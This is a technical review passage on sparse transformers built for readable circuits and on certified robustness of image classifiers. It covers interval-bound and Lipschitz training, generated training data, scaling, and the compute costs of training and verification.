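Sparse weights made small image networks faster to verify. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models that were much sparser than those networks. They wanted people to be able to read how a model computes its answers, and did not aim for formal proof. In their sparsest transformers, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

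Training starts with a dense model. After every update, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during the first half of training. The program applies a milder rule to activations, keeping the largest quarter. The models learned from Python code, and most have eight layers, internal vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context of 256 tokens.

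To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* uses one of them as an example, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that can do the job on its own:

1. Every neuron, attention channel and connection to the vector that passes between layers counts as a node. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.
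2. A trainable switch turns each node on or off. A node that is off stays frozen at its average value over the training data.
3. Training adjusts the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while the loss on the task stays at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Circuit size is the geometric mean across tasks of the number of edges that remain. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. An early layer detects quotation marks and identifies their kind, and an attention head later copies the kind to the end of the string.

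### The capability and compute lost to sparsity

When the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because those weights can be placed in more positions. Developers can therefore recover the lost capability by increasing the model's size, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run.

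Much of this comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest on dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for such blocks and about 60 trillion in its general-purpose units. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit the fast units, so a program has to either multiply all the zeros as well or use the general-purpose units, which are about 16 times slower. When fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, the general-purpose units become the better choice. They help less in training, because the program has to calculate updates for all the weights, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep.

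Better software can reduce the overhead. The 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes an independent implementation that trains about three times faster. But Gao and colleagues argue that hardware for scattered weights can never match the density of hardware for full blocks, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best dense ones. They also could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes both the size limit and the extra compute as unsolved.

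*Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), makes the activations sparse instead of the weights. Its five-layer model learned from short children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. From 35 models of different widths and sparsities, Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

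M is the number of neurons as a multiple of the model's vector length, and K is the number of activations kept. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets this. Korznikov and colleagues call this a moderate expansion, but their comparison with a fully dense model suggests that a larger one is needed. The main sparse model, with M = 32, had the same loss as a dense model with M = 4, so it needed eight times as many neurons. It also has to compute all 8,192 activations before picking the largest eight.

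This sparsity made the neurons easier to understand. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and then used the description to predict which texts would activate that neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Readable circuits and proofs

Researchers can use a readable circuit to predict where a model will fail. One of Gao and colleagues' models determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar capability failed in the same way. These failures are counterexamples, so they prove nothing about the inputs on which the model succeeds.

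A complete verifier might easily handle a circuit with nine edges, but the proof would apply to a model in which every other node is frozen at its average, not to the deployed model. How much the two models differ is disputed. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit severely damages the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits matter. But they concede that their circuits fail stricter tests in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes vary as they normally would. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results on natural-language tasks, then gives four lines of evidence that the search finds circuits that do not reflect how the model works.

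Researchers can also use the sparse models to explain single weights over all kinds of text, without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short program that identifies those places in a text. They then restored the weight only at the places the program identified. The program passed as an explanation if this undid at least 75% of the resulting increase in loss and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. It also had to keep working on ten sets of new text.

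| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation (%) |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues, Python code | 15.0 |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6 |
| Dense model of the same architecture, simple stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a dense pretrained model | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, where sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable explanation about sixfold. But in every model, at least 85% of the nonzero weights still lack one. The explanations that passed are also statistical. A program that accounts for 75% of a weight's effect on sampled text can miss rare inputs entirely, and a proof has to cover those inputs.

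The design of these models creates further obstacles for a verifier. Gao and colleagues keep GELU activations, softmax attention and a form of normalization. Their rule that retains only the largest activations also lets the output jump, because when two activations swap places across the cutoff, one drops to zero and the other appears at full size. Such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out the simplest kind of certificate. The *Sparse Transformer* uses the same kind of rule.

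### Proved properties and model sizes

Jia and colleagues provide proofs for individual predictions of small classifiers; their IMDB networks have hidden layers of 100 neurons. LipsLev provides such proofs for convolutional classifiers. Smoothing extends certificates to pretrained transformers, but these certificates hold only with high probability.

Among the models that generate text, only those of Newhouse and colleagues have a proved property, the Lipschitz bound. These models have up to 145 million parameters, while the image transformers in the 2025 verification competition had at most 76,000. Newhouse and colleagues do not use the bound to certify any predictions. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the large models multiply many of their matrices in 8-bit floating point, which has considerable rounding errors.

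The evidence for BitNet, with up to 3.9 billion parameters, covers accuracy, memory and speed. The evidence for the weight-sparse transformers, with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, comes from experiments on sampled text. Neither line of work has formally verified a property of a language model.

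## Model size, training data and compute

Larger networks and extra training images have both raised certified accuracy, usually by a few percentage points. The evidence is strongest for Lipschitz-constrained networks. For networks trained with interval bounds, the gains from size are modest, and an attempt to add large numbers of generated images failed. Certified training often takes less computing time than adversarial training, but tuning the settings and verifying the networks take far more. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, verifying ten trained networks took more than five times as long as the whole search for good settings.

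### Width and depth under interval training

Interval bounds loosen as a network gets wider or deeper, but adding depth loosens them more. For example, in a linear network with random weights of +1 and −1 and one hidden layer of n neurons, each input affects each output along n paths, and each path contributes +1 or −1. Interval arithmetic adds the sizes of these contributions and gets n, but most of them cancel, so the typical effect is about √n. The interval is therefore about √n times too wide, which is 10 times for 100 neurons and 20 times for 400. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 neurons to the 100-neuron network makes the interval about 100 times too wide.

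*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, a 2024 paper by Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev, examines network width and depth in theory and experiments, and recommends wider networks over deeper ones. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it found that a wide version of CNN7 had the best combination of depth and width for certified training.

In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues ran their search for Pareto fronts on five networks of different sizes, using CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The narrow, standard and wide versions of CNN7 have 32, 64 and 128 filters in their first layers and twice as many in the later ones. CNN5 is shallower and CNN9 is deeper. The listed layer sizes imply about 4 million parameters for CNN5, 17 million for the standard CNN7 and 35 million for the wide CNN7.

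The wide CNN7 gave strong trade-offs across the whole range, but smaller networks also reached the combined fronts. Standard CNN7 models made up more than half of the SABR front, mainly at the end with high certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP front included three standard CNN7 models and one CNN5, the CROWN-IBP front included one CNN5, and the front for pure interval training included one standard CNN7.

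Kaulen and colleagues call this experiment preliminary because they limited each proof to 300 seconds, which may favour smaller networks. Queries on the wide MTL-IBP models averaged 13.98 seconds, so fewer than 5% of them can have run for the full 300 seconds. Queries on the wide SABR models averaged 21.36 seconds, so up to 7% could have reached the limit. A longer limit could therefore add a few points of certified accuracy, enough to reorder a front. The standard CNN7 may have had an additional advantage, since the published compute figures for it come only from runs with a 1,000-second limit.

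The experiment compares certified networks only with one another. Kaulen and colleagues report no results for the same five designs under standard training, so the experiment does not show whether the accuracy gap between certified and standard training narrows as networks get larger.

On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues failed to certify between 746 and 793 of the 10,000 test images with a five-layer network, depending on the training method. With CNN7 they failed to certify between 610 and 632, about a fifth fewer. Part of this difference may come from tuning, which they did mainly on CNN7.

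Compute also directly restricts the choice of network. For Tiny ImageNet, Mao and colleagues doubled the step size of CNN7's last convolution so that it computes fewer positions and training takes less compute. They do not report how much this reduced accuracy.

### Why certified accuracy can fall as a network grows

A larger network can be more robust than a small one but have lower certified accuracy if the verifier misses more of the images on which it is robust. Suppose a small network is robust on 66% of images, and the verifier fails to certify robust images that make up 2% of the total. Its certified accuracy is then 64%. If a larger network is robust on 68% of images but the verifier misses 6%, its certified accuracy is 62%.

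Xiao and colleagues' 2018 results may include such a case. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their larger network had lower certified accuracy but also far more timeouts. If every timed-out image were robust, the larger network's true robust accuracy would be 51.0%, while the smaller network's could not exceed 47.8%.

Proofs are harder in a larger network because its bounds are looser and it has more unstable ReLUs. The standard CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on a CIFAR-10 image. Based on the shares of unstable ReLUs that Mao and colleagues measured at 2/255, 2,200 to 2,900 of them are unstable after pure interval training, and 3,500 to 7,900 after MTL-IBP. A wide CNN7 has twice as many ReLUs, so it would have twice as many unstable ones if the shares stayed the same.

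Proof times, however, grew only moderately with width. In Kaulen and colleagues' runs with a 300-second limit, proofs took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long for the wide CNN7 as for the narrow one with three of the four training methods. With the fourth, MTL-IBP, proofs took slightly less time for the wide models, averaging 13.98 seconds against 16.61. These averages cover different sets of models at different points on the trade-off, so they give only a rough idea of the effect of size.

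How much a verifier misses also depends on the training method. At 2/255, a complete verifier certified 1.4 points more than CROWN-IBP bounds alone for the interval-trained network, but 41 points more for the MTL-IBP network. It still found neither a proof nor a counterexample for 3.3% of the images with the MTL-IBP network, compared with 0.1% with the interval-trained network. A researcher who tested larger networks with CROWN-IBP bounds alone could easily mistake networks that are harder to verify for less robust ones.

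### Generated training images

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, added generated images to the training of four Lipschitz-constrained designs. The images came from a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into pictures, and this one had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, 70% generated and 30% real, so it took no more computation than before.

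Two of the designs were LOT and LiResNet, which Altstidl and colleagues call GloroNet. They tested these at an l2 radius of 36/255. The other two are SortNet and the older ℓ∞-dist Net, whose neurons compute distances, and both were tested at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Network | Real images only: natural / certified (%) | With generated images: natural / certified (%) |
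|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 57.19 / 34.00 | 62.02 / 37.53 |
| SortNet with dropout | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.29 / 41.32 |
| SortNet without dropout | 54.81 / 36.50 | 54.75 / 41.78 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 76.62 / 64.39 | 81.42 / 69.05 |
| LiResNet, largest version | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 |

Certified accuracy rose in every row, and natural accuracy rose clearly for ℓ∞-dist Net and LOT. The 5.28-point gain for SortNet without dropout overstates the benefit of generated images, because SortNet needed dropout when it was trained on real images alone. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to keep the network from memorizing the images. SortNet did better without dropout once generated images were added, and its gain over the best version trained without generated images is about two points.

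On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose from 32.92% to 36.56% for LOT and from 36.41% to 38.90% for LiResNet. SortNet's rose from 9.20% to 17.28%, but Altstidl and colleagues tested it on this dataset only without dropout, so that gain is probably inflated too.

Much of the improvement for LOT came from images that an earlier network already classified correctly. Compared with that network, which was trained on real images for 200 epochs, the best LOT network gained certificates for 698 test images and lost them for 246. The earlier network had classified 573 of the 698 correctly, but with too small a margin for a proof.

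### Where the gains level off

Training on more than about one million generated images barely improved certified accuracy. The 40-layer LOT network reached 68.93% with one million, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. LiResNet also levelled off at about one million images in all four sizes tested.

Adversarial training benefits from more generated images. Altstidl and colleagues cite earlier results in which two adversarially trained networks gained 2.65 and 2.52 points of robust accuracy when the number of generated images rose from one million to 100 million. In their own experiments, certified networks gained almost nothing from a tenfold increase, but those experiments stopped at ten million images, so the two ranges do not fully match.

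They use the gap between a network's accuracy on training images and on test images to explain the plateau. A large gap means the network has memorized features that do not carry over to new images. When SortNet was trained only on real images, removing dropout widened the gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points. Adding generated images nearly closed the gap in all four designs, and certified accuracy generally rose more where the gap shrank more. Once the gap is closed, adding more images brings little further improvement. Theory also predicts that the training and test losses of a 1-Lipschitz network converge as the dataset grows. Adversarial training seems to need more images for the two losses to converge.

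Another proposed limit is the Bayes error, the error rate that even a perfect classifier would have because some images are ambiguous. Altstidl and colleagues cite work suggesting that it may cap certified accuracy, but Hu, Zou and colleagues cite work that found no such limit in many standard datasets. Current networks are too far from either limit for these results to settle the question.

Longer training also helps more with generated images. When Altstidl and colleagues trained the 40-layer LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200, its certified accuracy rose from 67.58% to 69.05% with generated images but barely changed without them (64.53% to 64.39%). Two of the designs did better with generated images alone than with real images alone. In adversarial training, accuracy falls noticeably when generated images make up far more than 70% of the data.

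### Generated images and MTL-IBP

The same approach failed with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The next table shows natural and certified accuracy for two training lengths. For entries marked "partial", the verifier did not finish within 24 hours, so those figures cover only some of the test images.

| Generated images | 260 epochs: natural / certified (%) | 520 epochs: natural / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
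| None | 53.69 / 35.08 | 54.68 / 35.95 |
| 50,000 | 55.46 / 34.14 | 55.64 / 34.74 |
| 100,000 | 57.70 / 32.04 | 55.88 / 34.57 |
| 200,000 | 66.04 / 21.07 (partial) | 57.34 / 33.05 |
| 10 million | 94.82 / 0.00 | 95.09 / 0.00 |

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but their results may apply only to the training schedules they tested. With ten million images, natural accuracy was higher than that of CNN7 after standard training, so the certified loss had evidently stopped influencing the network. With 200,000 images, doubling the number of epochs restored most of the lost certified accuracy. This suggests that the schedule did not suit the larger dataset, for example because the interval loss took effect too late.

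### Larger Lipschitz networks

Lipschitz networks are best for studying the effect of model size alone, because their certificates cannot time out and do not loosen with depth when each layer has Lipschitz constant 1.

Altstidl and colleagues trained LOT at three sizes and LiResNet at four. These are their results on CIFAR-10 after the longest training:

| Network | Real images only: natural / certified (%) | With generated images: natural / certified (%) |
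|---|---|---|
| LOT, 10 layers | 76.75 / 63.81 | 80.59 / 68.07 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 76.49 / 63.63 | 80.98 / 68.66 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 76.62 / 64.39 | 81.42 / 69.05 |
| LiResNet, depth 6, width 128 | 77.56 / 64.14 | 78.54 / 66.60 |
| LiResNet, depth 12, width 128 | 78.28 / 64.79 | 78.89 / 67.07 |
| LiResNet, depth 18, width 128 | 78.41 / 64.87 | 79.43 / 67.56 |
| LiResNet, depth 18, width 256 | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 |

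With generated images, making LOT four times as deep added one point of certified accuracy. Adding the generated images raised certified accuracy by more than four points at every depth. Each figure comes from a single run, and Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or another small change can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The gain from each increase in size is therefore uncertain, although both designs improved with every increase when trained with generated images. Altstidl and colleagues did not try larger versions of their two designs for the l-infinity norm because these consist mostly of fully connected layers, whose computation grows with the square of the width.

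Later networks are much larger. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised natural accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy by 2.0. Increasing it to 512 million parameters and adding generated images to the training data raised them by another 7.7 and 8.5 points. The experiments with LOT and LiResNet suggest that much of this second gain came from the images. The largest LipNeXt's natural accuracy is still about three points below that of the far smaller WideResNet-28-10.

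Increasing model size has added little certified accuracy on ImageNet, where the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is barely ahead of the much smaller BRONet trained on generated images. The two models also differ in design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### The cost of a training step

Mao and colleagues express the cost of each training method as a multiple of T, the time that standard training needs for one batch of images. M is the number of attack steps, counting restarts, and K is the number of classes. For TAPS, t is the share of T spent on the part of the network that uses intervals. The table also gives measured hours for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, with "proof" covering the whole test set:

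| Method | Cost per batch | Training, 2/255 (h) | Proof, 2/255 (h) | Training, 8/255 (h) | Proof, 8/255 (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | T | – | – | – | – |
| PGD | (M + 1)T | 7.8 | – | 18 | – |
| Intervals only | 2T | 3.3 | 36 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T | 7.5 | 53 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 6.7 | 44 | 11 | 18 |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 10 | 75 | 6.1 | 16 |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 31 | 31 | 9.2 | 11 |

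The experiments at radius 2/255 ran on an Nvidia L4 graphics processor and those at 8/255 ran on an RTX 2080 Ti, so only times at the same radius are comparable.

Pure interval training was the fastest method measured, taking less than half as long as PGD training at 2/255 and about a sixth as long at 8/255. Training a network to be verifiable therefore does not have to take longer than training it to be robust.

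TAPS can need a lot of compute because it runs a separate attack for each class. With ten classes, ten attack steps and a fifth of the network's computation in the attacked part, a batch takes 1.6T + 22T = 23.6T. If the attacked part accounts for half of the computation, a batch takes 56T. In Mao and colleagues' best settings, the attacked part had five ReLU layers at 2/255 and one at 8/255, which explains why TAPS took about nine times as long as pure interval training at the smaller radius and three times as long at the larger one.

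The formulas overestimate the computation that attacks require. For PGD training at 8/255, with ten steps and three restarts, they give 31T, more than 15 times the figure for interval training. The measured ratio was about six. One likely reason is that an attack step needs gradients only for the image, not the weights.

### The cost of tuning and proof

Kaulen and colleagues ran each search and each proof on one Nvidia H100, a much faster processor. The next table gives the hours spent searching for good CNN7 settings and the average proof time per image in seconds. The proofs had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

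| Benchmark | Intervals only | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 95.70 h / 7.39 s | 318.13 h / 27.11 s | 226.83 h / 52.03 s | 236.68 h / 47.35 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 158.81 h / 13.69 s | 457.43 h / 9.10 s | 296.88 h / 15.54 s | 340.25 h / 11.73 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 757.65 h / 16.32 s | 1,567.99 h / 15.12 s | 1,494.89 h / 45.68 s | 1,576.51 h / 37.43 s |

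Kaulen and colleagues do not say explicitly whether the hours cover all 300 trials or only one of the three seeds, but they describe them as the total cost of discovery, which suggests all 300. If so, an average trial at 2/255 took 19 minutes for pure interval training and 47 minutes for MTL-IBP. If the hours are per seed, the totals and the times per trial are three times as high.

At a radius of 2/255, verifying one MTL-IBP model on 10,000 test images took about 131 hours, compared with 20.5 hours for one interval-trained model. Verifying all ten MTL-IBP models selected from the front took 1,315 hours. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the long verification times at this radius to the large share of images that only a complete verifier can certify. At 8/255, faster methods can decide most images, and MTL-IBP models took no longer to verify than purely interval-trained ones.

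More accurate models can also take longer to verify. On Tiny ImageNet, verifying one of the retuned MTL-IBP models took about 104 hours, while the less accurate model of Mao and colleagues took 1.4 hours on a slower processor. The two groups used different verifiers, so the times are only roughly comparable. The main cause of the difference is probably the retuned model's much lower weight on the interval loss, which constrained the network less and left more for the verifier to compute.

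Developers can save more compute by shortening the verification time limit than by running fewer search trials. Cutting the time limit to a tenth barely changed the CIFAR-10 fronts, whereas halving the number of trials reduced the area under the fronts by 1% to 8%, depending on the benchmark and method. The largest loss was for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, where important improvements came late in the search. Kaulen and colleagues therefore advise reducing the time limit first. They also argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

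They trained on batches of 512 images to make full use of the processor and speed up their search, but this may have lowered accuracy. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet usually used batches of 128. In their preliminary experiments, larger batches hurt certified training, though they do not say by how much.

Search time grew more slowly than network size. These figures are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes:

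| Network | Parameters (millions) | Search, intervals only (h) | Search, MTL-IBP (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 4 | 62.95 | 113.69 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 9 | 75.45 | 182.16 |
| Standard CNN7 | 17 | 95.70 | 236.68 |
| Wide CNN7 | 35 | 164.31 | 409.45 |

The wide CNN7 has about eight times as many parameters as CNN5, and its search took 2.6 to 3.6 times as long. The search used fast incomplete verifiers, so the different time limits for the final proofs do not affect this comparison.

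### Scaling laws and the range of sizes tested

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data or compute. Altstidl and colleagues leave fitting such a law for certified accuracy to future work, and neither Mao and colleagues nor Kaulen and colleagues fit one.

Their data would hardly support a reliable formula. The controlled comparison of interval-trained networks covers only 4 to 35 million parameters, on one dataset at one radius. The evidence for Lipschitz networks extends to two billion parameters, but the design, dataset and training images often changed along with the size. The cleanest comparison across a large increase in size is LipNeXt's on CIFAR-10, but it includes only two sizes, one four times the other, which is too few to tell whether another fourfold increase would help as much.
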